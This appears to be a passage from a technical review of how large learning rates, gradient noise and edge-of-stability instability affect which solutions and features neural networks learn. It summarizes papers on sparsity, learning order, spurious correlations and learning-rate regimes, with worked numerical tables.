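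However, the shrinkage can be uneven across coefficients. For each coefficient, the total logarithm of the shrinkage, which Even and colleagues call the gain, is roughly the sum of zⱼ² over training. If the weights start at a small scale α, training approximately minimizes a weighted sum of |βⱼ|, where each weight is ln(1/α) plus half the gain. Coefficients with larger gains are therefore penalized more heavily.

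With full batches, the early gradient is largest on the coefficients the target needs, so these become the most expensive. In single-example gradients, the random inputs spread the error over all the coefficients, so the cost rises fairly evenly. Take α = 0.1, and suppose the data allow either one coefficient of 3.1 or two of 2.19:

| Gain | Cost of one coefficient of 3.1 | Cost of two coefficients of 2.19 |
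|---|---|---|
| 3 on the single coefficient only | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 on all three | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The uneven gain shifts the preference toward the dense solution, while the even gain strengthens the preference for the sparse one. In Even and colleagues' experiment with 20 examples and three non-zero coefficients out of 30, raising the learning rate lowered SGD's test loss and raised that of full-batch gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the rate at which training diverges, above the range covered by their convergence proof. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to any number of layers.

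### A second effect of finite steps

Full-batch steps do not always hinder sparse solutions. In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) identify a second term, the drift, which Even and colleagues treated as negligible at moderate learning rates. A small step adds about zⱼ² to the gain and about ⅔zⱼ³ to the drift. The drift therefore builds up while the gradient keeps the same sign, and it can reduce the penalty on a needed coefficient. When the gradient alternates in sign at the edge of stability, its contributions to the drift cancel while the gain keeps growing.

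They illustrate this with a problem that has the two solutions in the table above. Gradient descent ended close to the sparse solution at a learning rate of 0.3, but at 0.4 it oscillated and put more weight on the other two coefficients. The sparse solution has a sharpness of 6.2, so it is stable only at rates below 0.32, while the limit for the dense solution is 0.46. Stability alone would therefore prevent convergence to the sparse solution at 0.4. The drift helps explain why training ended close to it at 0.3, where both solutions were stable.

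Mini-batches do not guarantee success either. On a harder problem with 48 examples and four non-zero coefficients out of 768, neither full-batch gradient descent nor SGD with batches of 12 recovered the target accurately at a learning rate of 0.35. A modified update that shifted the gain to coefficients with small gradients came much closer. Sanyal and colleagues also calculated gain and drift for a vision Transformer, and the runs with the most drift had the lowest effective rank in their attention layers. They call this result only suggestive because their calculation ignores how the singular directions rotate during training and because their optimizer, Muon, does not apply gradient descent to each coordinate separately. The comparison also covers only three training configurations.

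### Spreading a signal across pathways

In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar conflict between sparsity and stability in networks with several parallel pathways. Each pathway multiplies its input by L weight matrices, and the network adds the results. Under gradient flow, a pathway that starts slightly ahead grows faster than the others and ends up representing almost all of a target component.

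If pathway h carries strength σₕ and its layers are balanced, the sharpness for that component is

L × Σₕ σₕ^(2−2/L)

With more than two layers the exponent is above 1, so splitting the component between pathways lowers the sharpness. Dividing it equally among H pathways multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L−1). For a component of strength 1 in a network with four pathways of four layers each:

| Pathways sharing the component equally | Sharpness | Stable at rates up to |
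|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

At learning rates above 0.5, training still begins by concentrating the component in one pathway, because the sharpness is low while the weights are small. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the parameters start to oscillate, which gradually transfers strength to the other pathways until the solution is stable. If the rate is too high, the leading pathway can jump across zero and the transfer fails. Kim and Lee derive a limit on the learning rate that protects against this failure, and show that the limit rises with depth relative to the ordinary stability threshold. They suggest that warmup may help by delaying the large steps until the leading pathway has formed.

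The same shift from one pathway to two occurred in a nonlinear tanh network. Large steps also made pathways of different depths share a component that gradient flow would place mostly in the shallower one. Sharing a component makes the solution less sparse in its use of pathways, but it need not raise the rank of the function the network computes.

### Which effects need noise

Continuous-time models help separate the effects of noise from those of instability, because they have no finite steps that can overshoot. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that gradient flow with SGD-like noise finds solutions that generalize better than those of gradient flow alone. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, in *SGD vs GD*, show that in a two-layer linear network, gradient flow preserves the initial rank while label noise lowers it from any starting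 point. Gradient flow can still learn strong components first, since the weak ones stay small without reaching exactly zero. The effective rank can therefore be low without noise, but in this model the exact rank falls only with noise.

Noise can also help training leave a higher-rank solution when there is an explicit penalty on large weights. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) uses a 2×2 matrix with one missing entry, where filling in a large value gives rank one and a small value gives rank two. In the hardest cases, full-batch gradient descent almost always stayed at rank two, while SGD could jump to rank one. The jump required a learning rate and weight penalty too large for SGD to fit the data, so the researchers had to lower both afterward.

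Both shrinking unneeded coefficients in these models and collapsing neurons onto invariant sets therefore depend on noise. A large learning rate strengthens that noise and can sustain it by keeping the training loss high, but smaller batches or noisy labels can also supply it. A large step is enough to make full-batch training unstable, even without noise. The effect of this instability on sparsity depends on which solutions are flat. It can favour sparse coefficients when the inputs have a non-zero mean, and dense coefficients or shared pathways in other cases. The role of noise is less certain for image classifiers, because Andriushchenko and colleagues made their direct comparison with full-batch training in a diagonal linear network.

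## Which patterns are learned first

Some claims that large learning rates favour "simpler" solutions are about which patterns in the data a network uses. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. One network might learn to tell the animals apart by shape and another by background. The two networks could have the same sharpness and rank but classify a cow on a beach differently.

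The order of learning matters because once a network fits an example using one pattern, that example provides little gradient for learning another. With logistic loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score the network gives the correct class. This factor is 0.5 when m = 0 and 0.0067 when m = 5, about 75 times smaller.

### How one pattern can block another

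Li, Wei and Ma (2020) illustrate a common observation in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with two initial learning rates. The run at 0.01 did better than the run at 0.1 on both training and validation images for 60 passes through the data. The run at 0.1 overtook it only after they lowered the learning rate.

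To explain this, they built a dataset in which each input has two parts, either of which can be blank. One part contains a linear pattern, which is a random point in d dimensions whose class depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls on. A linear rule fits this pattern, but finding the boundary takes many examples when d is large. The other part contains a repetitive pattern, which is a point along one of three nearly parallel directions. The middle direction belongs to one class and the outer two belong to the other. No linear rule fits this pattern, but a network can memorize it from a few examples because there are only three directions.

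Their informal version of the result uses these proportions:

| Patterns in the example | Share of training data | Teaches the linear pattern at a small rate | Teaches the linear pattern at a large rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 20% | yes | yes |
| Repetitive only | 20% | no | no |
| Both | 60% | hardly | yes |

At a small learning rate, the network quickly memorizes the repetitive pattern. It then fits the examples that contain both patterns, so their gradients shrink before the network has learned much about the linear pattern from them. That leaves only 20% of the data for learning the linear pattern, which needs the most examples.

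At a large learning rate, noise keeps changing which ReLU neurons are active. To learn the repetitive pattern, the network must tell three almost identical directions apart. This requires a precise arrangement of active neurons, so the network can't learn that pattern yet and learns the linear pattern from 80% of the data. After the learning rate drops, it learns the repetitive pattern from the examples that contain only that pattern.

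The formal theorem assumes a much smaller linear-only group. Suppose d is 1,000 and there are 100,000 training examples. About 500 of them contain only the linear pattern, which is too few to locate a boundary in 1,000 dimensions. The small-rate network misclassifies a constant fraction of such examples at test time. The large-rate network's error is on the order of √(d/N) times the small-rate network's, where N is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about a tenth here. But linear-only examples make up just 0.5% of the data, so the proven difference in overall accuracy is small.

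The proof covers a very wide two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, trained with logistic loss and weight decay. It replaces mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise added to full-batch gradients, and sets the initial weights to match the noise level that the large rate sustains. The small-rate run reaches an equal or lower training loss, so unfinished training does not explain its higher error.

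Li, Wei and Ma also tested the idea on real images by adding a memorizable 7×7-pixel patch to CIFAR-10. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% had both. A small-rate network learned the patch almost immediately, while a large-rate network learned it only after the rate dropped. The small-rate network reached 70% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with about 83% when it trained on the original dataset. Some of this gap could come from the patch-only images, but the early learning of the patch fits the theory. When the researchers added noise inside a small-rate network, it also learned the patch only after they reduced the noise, which supports noise as the cause of the delay.

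### Learning a threshold

Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* that the large learning rates in that proof are still small enough for the descent lemma to apply. Their own example requires instability and has no gradient noise.

Each input is a list of d numbers. One of them, at a random position, is 3 or −3 plus noise, and its sign gives the class. The rest are noise with variance 1. The network is

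f(x) = a⁺ Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

If the bias b is zero and the two output weights are equal and opposite, the network's output is a multiple of the sum of the inputs. With d = 200, a signal of 3 is then added to noise of typical size 14. A bias of −2 removes most of the noise, because only inputs larger than 2 in absolute value affect the output. It reduces the average signal to about 1.1 and the noise to about 1.5.

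Ahn and colleagues trained this network with full-batch gradient descent and logistic loss, stopping every run at a flow time of 10. At learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025, the bias barely changed. At 0.0025, it decreased noticeably, while the loss rose and fell and the sum of the output weights swung between positive and negative. Test accuracy increased with the learning rate.

They explain this with a simplified model of early training that tracks only b and A = d(a⁺ + a⁻). The loss depends on the product A·g(b), where g(b) is the average of ReLU(z + b) over standard Gaussian noise z. The loss is lowest when this product is zero and rises equally on both sides. Lowering b reduces g(b), which brings the product closer to zero whether A is positive or negative, so every swing of A lowers b.

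The swings die out only if the learning rate is below the stability limit for A, which is 4/(d²g(b)²). At b = 0 this equals 8π/d², or about 0.00063 for d = 200. Below that rate, A settles and b stays within order 1/d² of zero. At a learning rate of 0.0025, the swings can stop only once g(b) has halved from 0.4 to 0.2, which requires the bias b to fall to about −0.5.

The proof covers the simplified model's final state, so training that model longer at a small rate would not produce a threshold. It doesn't establish the same for the full network. Ahn and colleagues also saw biases fall steadily in oscillating runs of a wider two-layer network and a ResNet-18.

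### A weak feature that every example shares

Oscillation can also help a network learn a feature that it would otherwise ignore. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies data in which every example contains a weak feature and most also contain a strong one. For example, the weak feature could be an object's shape and the strong one a typical background. The network needs the weak feature for test examples that lack the strong one.

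The two-layer network uses squared ReLU activations, squared loss and fixed output weights. Let f be the output for the correct class, with a target of 1. On an example with both features, a training step multiplies an active neuron's response to the strong feature by 1 + k(1 − f) and its response to the weak feature by 1 + εk(1 − f). Here k is proportional to the learning rate, and ε is the squared ratio of the weak feature's size to the strong feature's.

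In their experiment, k is 1.2 and ε is 0.04. If we ignore noise and the weak feature's small contribution to f, the output alternates between 0.53 and 1.30. Each pair of steps multiplies the strong response by 1.56 and then 0.64, which returns it to its starting value. The same two steps multiply the weak response by 1.022 and then 0.986, so it grows by about 0.8% every two steps and a hundredfold in about 1,200 steps. With very small steps, a hundredfold rise in the strong response increases the weak one by only about 20% before the error reaches zero and the growth stops.

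Lu and colleagues prove that a small learning rate leaves the weak feature close to its initial level, while a run that oscillates learns it for at least one of the two classes at some point. But they assume the oscillation instead of proving it. Their theorem requires the output on examples with the strong feature to always miss its target by at least a fixed amount. The theorem's range of large rates also appears to be too low by a factor of two. For the network and loss as they define them, this range lies below the stability threshold, where the output would settle instead of oscillating. The rate in their experiment is above the threshold.

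Ranade and Sahai (2026) show in *The Fourth Quadrant* that a large learning rate η can pick up a weak shared signal even in a linear model. Each training example contains the same signal of size √γ and its own nuisance vector of squared length d, perpendicular to all the others. SGD goes through the data once, and an example's nuisance vector does not affect the prediction until SGD has used that example, so each new example multiplies the remaining error in the signal by 1 − ηγ. Using an example again would multiply its error by 1 − η(γ + d).

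With 100 examples, γ = 100 and d = 50,000, their formulas give the following errors after one pass, where always predicting zero has an error of 1:

| Learning rate | Multiplier on signal error | Multiplier on a reused example | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | −9.0 | 24 | 0.07 |

At the large learning rate, the network learns the signal but badly overshoots the label on every training example. Further passes at that rate make both errors worse. Training at the small rate until the network fits the data perfectly would still leave a test error of 0.70. The large rate's advantage therefore depends on stopping after one pass, and would disappear if we compared runs at equal training loss.

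### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

The models above specify in advance which features are useful and which are misleading. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) measured which examples benefit in networks trained on photographs, in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks, using full-batch gradient descent and squared loss on 10,000 images. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies. One continued at the edge of stability. They halved the learning rate of the other, which took it off the edge until its sharpness had doubled. They compared the copies at equal flow time.

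They tracked four groups of 50 images:

| Group | Faster progress |
|---|---|
| Typical images, close to the average of their class | away from the edge |
| Images whose nearest neighbours are a mix of both classes | away from the edge |
| Images altered to lie far from the other class | at the edge |
| Typical images with the wrong label | at the edge |

The self-stabilization theory described earlier suggests why. Oscillation moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, so a group of images benefits if its loss also falls in that direction. Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient lined up with the sharpest direction. When they moved the altered images the same distance in random directions, the alignment fell sharply and most of the advantage disappeared. A group's gradient must also stay large. With cross-entropy, gradients shrink on images the network classifies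 confidently, and only the mislabelled group benefited.

The result also depended on the data. On the cats and dogs task, images with mixed neighbours were furthest from their class averages and gained most. In a single run on this task, staying at the edge made the network more robust to small adversarial changes in these images. When the researchers altered the outlying images more strongly, those images gained instead and the robustness advantage reversed. The selective effect appeared in other architectures but weakened as the number of classes grew.

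Faster progress on wrongly labelled images is closer to memorizing errors than to preferring simple patterns, although these experiments measure the speed of learning and not the final test accuracy.

### Spurious correlations and compressibility

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the class in the training data but not in the test data, as colour does in the Colored MNIST experiment described at the start. Barsbey and colleagues ran similar tests on several other datasets. In Double MNIST, the class is the left digit, but a brighter right digit matches the class in 97.5% of training images. In MNIST-CIFAR, the class is the object in a photograph, and an accompanying digit matches the class in 90%. The parity dataset uses strings of bits instead of images. CelebA contains photographs of faces, in which gender and hair colour are correlated.

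They also measured how much test accuracy each network kept after they removed between 10% and 90% of its neurons or filters. A value of 1 would mean that removal cost nothing. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest value across learning rates:

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | Accuracy kept after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 |
| Parity | Fully connected | 55.3–85.7% | 0.56–0.78 |
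| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 35.2–35.4% | 0.93–0.94 |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2% | 0.34–0.61 |

Both measures generally rose with the learning rate, but the size of the effect varied greatly. They hardly changed for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR.

Tuning other settings often gave similar accuracy. With ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, tuning the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 91.2% for momentum and 90.3% for batch size. On Double MNIST, an L2 penalty on the weights reached 97.1%, compared with 96.4% for the learning rate. Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the best accuracy on both datasets. Large rates are therefore useful because they reliably improve accuracy and compressibility together, though they are not uniquely good at preventing reliance on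 spurious patterns.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large rates help by making the network confidently wrong on some examples early in training. Suppose the network relies on colour, which matches the class in 975 of 1,000 examples, and gives the class suggested by colour a score of m. With logistic loss, the 25 examples where colour suggests the wrong class contribute about 10% of the total loss when m = 1 and 95% when m = 5. Large rates increase the scores quickly, so these examples soon dominate the gradient and make the network rely less on colour. Runs in which such conflicting examples reached a larger share of the loss had higher test accuracy, though this correlation doesn't prove the mechanism.

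In these experiments, sparse activations are unlikely to explain the benefits of large learning rates, because accuracy and compressibility began to improve at rates too low to make activations sparser.

### Do these accounts agree?

Findings differ on which patterns large learning rates favour. In the model of Li, Wei and Ma, a large rate makes the network learn a linear rule before a nonlinear one. In the model of Ahn and colleagues, a small rate leaves the bias near zero, where the network can be linear, and only a large rate produces the nonlinear threshold. Large rates help networks stop relying on an easily learned colour cue in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, but they make networks fit wrong labels faster in those of Kwag and colleagues. Some of these effects require gradient noise, while others require instability.

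Large rates can also remove useful features. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studies a diagonal linear network that has already learned one task and then trains on another. Large rates made the network forget features that the second task did not need. This does harm only if those features are needed again.

Whether a learning order helps depends on which pattern remains reliable. Suppose the two patterns in Li, Wei and Ma's dataset come from medical scans. The linear pattern is an artefact of the scanner, and the repetitive pattern is a real sign of disease. They always agree in the training data, but a new hospital uses a different scanner. Here are made-up scores for a new scan on which they disagree, chosen to follow the learning order in the theorem. A positive total is correct:

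| Learning rate | Score from scanner artefact | Score from sign of disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small throughout | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Large, then lowered | −4 | +2 | −2 |

The large-rate network is wrong because it learned the easily fitted artefact from most of the scans. If the linear pattern were the real sign and the repetitive pattern were the artefact, the same learning order would make the large-rate network right and the small-rate network wrong.

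The correction that Barsbey and colleagues describe cannot help here, because no training scan contradicts the artefact. If 2.5% of the scans contradicted it, a network relying on the artefact would be confidently wrong on those scans, and a large learning rate might reduce that reliance. Neither paper establishes whether this would outweigh the advantage of having learned the artefact first.

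## Where small-step behaviour ends

Instability and gradient noise both make training depart from gradient flow, but they start to matter at different learning rates. There are at least four places to draw the line between small and large steps:

| Boundary | Where it lies | How abrupt it is |
|---|---|---|
| The first steps become unstable | 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial sharpness | sharp in very wide networks, blurred in narrow ones |
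| Rising sharpness reaches the threshold during the run | 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness along gradient flow in that time | fairly sharp |
| Gradient flow stops being accurate | depends on how much error is acceptable | gradual |
| Noise changes the solution | a value of η/B, where B is the batch size | usually gradual |

The first two boundaries can be far apart. In the image classifier whose sharpness rose about 350-fold along gradient flow, a run at a learning rate of 0.01 starts out stable and enters the edge of stability only when the sharpness reaches 200. The two boundaries nearly coincide in the kernel regime, where the sharpness hardly changes under squared loss.

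Changing the batch size changes the learning rate at which noise starts to matter, but not the full loss. Suppose noise starts to affect the solution when η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, exceeds 0.001, and full-batch training becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.1. With batches of 10, noise matters above a learning rate of 0.01, well before instability. The two limits are equal at a batch size of 100. With batches of 1,000, noise would matter only above a learning rate of 1, so instability comes first.

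*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes these two cases as noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training. *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) adds a regime dominated by a large first step, and finds that test error behaves differently in each. The limits also affect each other in practice. Andreyev and Beneventano found that small batches keep the full-batch sharpness below 2/η.

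In the deep linear model described earlier, noise removes a component of the target if the component is weaker than a cut-off proportional to the learning rate. Raising the rate therefore removes components one at a time, so there is no single critical noise strength for a whole network.

### Leaving gradient flow

Gradient descent holds the gradient fixed during each step, while gradient flow updates it continuously. Lee and Lee measure the resulting discrepancy, which they call the first-order alias. For plain SGD, it is half the relative change in the gradient from one step to the next. They treat gradient flow as inaccurate once the alias exceeds 1%.

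On a quadratic with curvature λ and learning rate η, the alias is ηλ/2. It is 1% at a hundredth of the stability threshold and 100% at the threshold. With several directions, the alias depends on where the gradient points. For example, with curvatures of 200 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.009, the alias is 90% along the steep direction. But the error in that direction shrinks by a fifth at each step, so the remaining gradient soon lies almost entirely along the flat direction, where the alias is only 0.45%.

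The sharpness can be close to 2/η while most of the movement is along flatter directions. This helps explain why *Rod Flow* (2026), a continuous-time model of the edge of stability, treats gradient flow as accurate until the sharpness reaches that threshold.

The angle between consecutive gradients is a less sensitive warning sign, because its cosine falls below 1 in proportion to the square of the alias. For plain SGD, the cosine is at least 0.9998 when the alias is 1%, and at least about 0.98 when it is 10%.

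Lee and Lee trained a small tanh network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, using learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, batches of 4,096 images and 200,000 steps per run. The optimizers included plain SGD and several forms of momentum. To compare them, Lee and Lee multiplied each learning rate by the total weight that the optimizer eventually gives to a gradient, which is 10 for standard momentum of 0.9. They found three regimes, shown here for plain SGD:

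| Learning rate | Flow time covered | Effect of raising the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00005 | 0.02 to 10 | lower final sharpness, little change in loss |
| 0.00005 to 0.003 | 10 to 600 | higher final sharpness, much lower loss |
| Above 0.003 | over 600 | final sharpness falls in proportion to 1/η |

The alias grows from below 1% to around 100% within the middle regime, so gradient flow gradually loses accuracy before training reaches the edge.

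The boundary at 0.00005 mostly reflects how long the runs lasted. At the lowest rates, training had barely begun when the runs ended. The low-rate runs nearly coincide at equal flow time, so their sharpness reaches its minimum after about 10 units of flow time, whatever the rate. Running ten times as many steps should therefore move the boundary to about 0.000005. Matveev and colleagues stopped their runs at equal training loss instead, and found no separate low-rate regime.

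After the adjustment for total weight, the boundary at the edge of stability ranged from 0.0007 to 0.05 across optimizers, a factor of about 70. Each optimizer has its own stability threshold, but the sharpness at which each became unstable at its boundary varied much less, from about 540 to 900. The network and data thus largely determined how high the sharpness rose, while the optimizer determined how much sharpness was stable. A convolutional network and a small vision Transformer also showed three regimes, with different sharpness curves.

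At still higher learning rates, the threshold falls below the initial sharpness. The sharpness then settles below its starting value, so there is no overall progressive sharpening.

### Loss spikes and sharpness spikes

Near the start of training, the usual sign of a large step is a catapult, which in very wide networks with squared loss begins at 2/λ₀. Kalra and Barkeshli examined how this boundary changes with depth and width. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and recorded the lowest learning rate at which the loss rose above its initial value, the lowest at which the sharpness did so, and the highest at which training did not diverge. Two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss gave very different results:

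| | 5 layers, 512 channels | 10 layers, 128 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss starts to spike | 2.8/λ₀ | 36.8/λ₀ |
| Sharpness starts to spike | 5.7/λ₀ | 39.4/λ₀ |
| Training diverges above | 17.1/λ₀ | 48.5/λ₀ |

In the shallower, wider network, learning rates between 2.8/λ₀ and 5.7/λ₀ made the loss rise while the sharpness fell. Above that range, both rose before they fell. The deeper, narrower network could train at more than 30/λ₀ without a spike in loss or sharpness. On average, as networks got deeper or narrower, the learning rate at which the loss spiked increased until it matched the rate at which training diverged.

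A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the steps are small. Kalra and Barkeshli also measured the sharpness after the early changes had settled. With squared loss, it was roughly constant at low learning rates and started to drop steeply at learning rates near 2/λ₀. This happened at every depth and width they tested, whether or not the loss spiked. The drop was more gradual in deep or narrow networks and with smaller batches.

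The two-layer linear model from the discussion of catapults shows how curvature can fall without a loss spike. Each step multiplies the output f by 1 − ηλ + η²f²/n, where λ is the kernel and n is the width. Suppose η = 1.25, λ = 2 and f = 1, so ηλ is 2.5:

| Width | Multiplier on the output | Change in loss | λ after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | −1.50 | more than doubles | 2.00 |
| 2 | −0.72 | roughly halves | 1.06 |

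The stability threshold is 1.6, so the narrow network gets below it in a single step, but the wide network's error has to grow large first.

The extra term η²f²/n is zero if the output starts at zero. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the initial output of real networks to zero, the learning rate at which the loss spiked no longer depended on depth or width. This supports the explanation, although they analysed only the linear model directly.

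A loss spike also does not necessarily mean that the network has crossed a ridge into a different valley. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the loss along a straight line from the initial parameters to those reached after the catapult. In the five-layer network, the loss on this line rose above its initial value only at rates of 5.7/λ₀ or more, where the sharpness also spiked. At lower catapult rates, the line reached the flatter region without passing through high loss.

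### How the loss function changes the limit

Kalra and Barkeshli found that, with cross-entropy, training diverged at a higher multiple of 1/λ₀ in wider networks. Haas and colleagues explain why width affects this limit differently for the two losses. They consider the standard parameterization, in which every layer has the same learning rate.

In a network of width n, one step of SGD changes each output weight by about η times the activation of its neuron. These n changes all move the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about ηn. The gradient for a hidden neuron contains an output weight of typical size n^(−1/2), so its activation changes by only about η√n. A learning rate can therefore keep the hidden activations bounded as the network gets wider while the outputs grow without bound.

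Haas and colleagues work out what happens in networks with at least two hidden layers when the number of steps stays fixed as the width grows. For a network of width 10,000, ignoring constants, the cross-entropy results are:

| Learning rate shrinks as | Size of outputs | Change in features after the first layer | Squared loss at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1 | 0.01 | stable |
| n^(−3/4) | 10 | 0.1 | diverges |
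| n^(−1/2) | 100 | 1 | diverges |

If the learning rate shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2), the hidden activations diverge under both losses.

The losses differ because large outputs increase the gradients of squared loss but not those of cross-entropy. Haas and colleagues use the term "controlled divergence" for the regime in which outputs grow with width but training remains stable. At the largest learning rates in this regime, hidden features change by an amount that does not shrink with width, although the change in the first layer's features still shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider. Under squared loss in the standard parameterization, any learning rate large enough to keep features changing in the infinite-width limit makes training diverge.

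The theory also fits Kalra and Barkeshli's finding about divergence. In the standard parameterization, 2/λ₀ shrinks as 1/n, where n is the network's width. If the highest usable learning rate under cross-entropy shrinks only as n^(−1/2), it becomes a larger multiple of 1/λ₀ as the network gets wider.

Haas and colleagues tested these predictions on fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide. In deep networks of width n, the largest stable learning rate for SGD shrank roughly as n^(−1/2) under cross-entropy and as 1/n under squared loss. In networks with one hidden layer trained under cross-entropy, this rate hardly depended on width, as the theory predicts for a network with no weights between hidden layers.

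Haas and colleagues measured the alignment between updates and activations in Transformers and found that it barely depended on width. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the large usable rates, which is that updates lose this alignment in wide networks, so their effects stop adding up.

They also predicted that cross-entropy would clearly outperform squared loss under the standard parameterization but not under μP, which gives each layer its own scaling. In eight-layer networks, the difference in training accuracy between the losses was indeed much smaller under μP. Part of cross-entropy's practical advantage may therefore come from allowing larger learning rates, not from being a better measure of error.

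### Learning rate and feature-learning strength together

The range of usable learning rates depends on more than width and loss function. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided the network's output by a constant γ and varied γ together with the learning rate. A small γ gives lazy training, while a large γ requires the features to change a lot before the output reaches its target.

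Their explanation uses a model with one weight w, which starts at 1, and output (w^L − 1)/γ, where L is the depth. The target is 1. For L = 3, the kernel at the start and at the solution, and the learning rates at which each would become unstable, are:

| γ | Kernel at start | Kernel at solution | Limit from the start | Limit at the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90,000 | 91,200 | 0.000022 | 0.000022 |
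| 1 | 9 | 22.7 | 0.22 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.42 | 2,200 | 4.7 |

When γ is small, the weight hardly moves, and the initial curvature gives the right limit on the learning rate. When γ is 100, the weight has to grow to 4.7, which raises the kernel almost 500-fold, so the limit calculated from the initial curvature is too high by the same factor. In general, the highest usable learning rate grows as γ² for small γ and as γ^(2/L) for large γ.

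The learning rate also has a useful minimum, of order γ²/T for small γ and γ/T for large γ, where T is the number of steps. With γ = 100 and 1,000 steps, the rate must be around 0.1 or higher for the features to change noticeably, even though 0.1 would be thousands of times too high at γ = 0.01. In networks with more than two layers, the minimum grows faster with γ than the maximum does, so for a given number of steps, no learning rate works once γ is large enough.

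The width of the catapult range depends on the loss function. With squared loss and small γ, catapults occur only in a narrow band of learning rates around γ². With cross-entropy, they occur between roughly γ² and γ, which is a hundredfold range when γ is 0.01. The range is wider because cross-entropy gradients stay bounded when the output overshoots.

Atanasov and colleagues found the predicted pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and vision Transformers as they varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. The shape of the usable region depended on the loss function but not on the architecture. At large γ, they found no catapults in their searches. The loss stayed on a long plateau while the features changed, and the sharpness rose to about 2/η when the loss dropped.

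Networks with large γ usually did at least as well as those with γ = 1 when trained for enough steps, but they did worse when trained for too few. A short run can therefore make strong feature learning look harmful. Each step used new examples, so these results do not cover overfitting from many passes over the same dataset.

### The best initial rates

A learning rate that keeps training stable is not necessarily the best one to start with. The rate usually falls during training, so it can start above the highest rate at which the network would converge. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) asked how far above that limit it should start in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*

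One study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed initial learning rate, then either lowered the rate or averaged weights saved at several points in training. Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which make the output independent of the size of many weights. As these weights grow, a fixed learning rate changes their direction less and less. To prevent this, the study made the whole network insensitive to the size of its weights and kept that size constant.

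At low initial rates, the network converged. At higher rates, the loss levelled off above zero, and at the highest the accuracy was no better than chance. The best final accuracy came from a narrow band just above the highest rate that allowed convergence:

| Initial learning rate | After lowering the rate |
|---|---|
| Low enough to converge | little or no improvement |
| Just above the convergence threshold | highest accuracy, almost the same for every smaller final rate |
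| Well above it | lower accuracy, which depends on the final rate |

No constant learning rate that let training converge matched the accuracy in the middle row. Gradient noise vanishes at a solution when the network can fit every training example, so noise of constant strength cannot explain why training fails to settle. The convergence threshold probably reflects mini-batch instability, but slow convergence also matters, since the threshold shifts with the number of passes through the data. Sadrtdinov and colleagues describe the threshold as a small zone rather than an exact value.

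They also compared the solutions reached from the same starting point with different final rates. When the initial rate was in the best band, these solutions were close together, and the error stayed low along straight lines between them. When the initial rate was higher, they were far apart, with high training error between them. The best initial rates therefore seem to lead training into one broad region of good solutions before the rate falls. At higher rates, training keeps moving between regions of varying quality. At very low rates, the network settled at solutions so unstable that raising the rate afterwards could cause a catapult.

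Sadrtdinov and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which any one of 16 features was enough to identify the class. They trained networks on it at different initial learning rates, then tested each network on examples containing only one feature. At low initial rates, accuracy was similar for all 16 features, but the network couldn't reliably identify the class from any one alone. Near the convergence threshold, the network relied much more on a few features. At higher rates, it became worse at using any of them.

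The corresponding test for photographs used patterns at different spatial frequencies, from broad areas of colour to fine detail. The network relied on medium frequencies most when the initial learning rate was in the best band. Other research has linked these frequencies to good generalization. The preference for fewer features therefore peaks at an intermediate learning rate instead of rising steadily with the rate. The experiments show that relying on fewer features correlates with higher accuracy, but not that it causes it.

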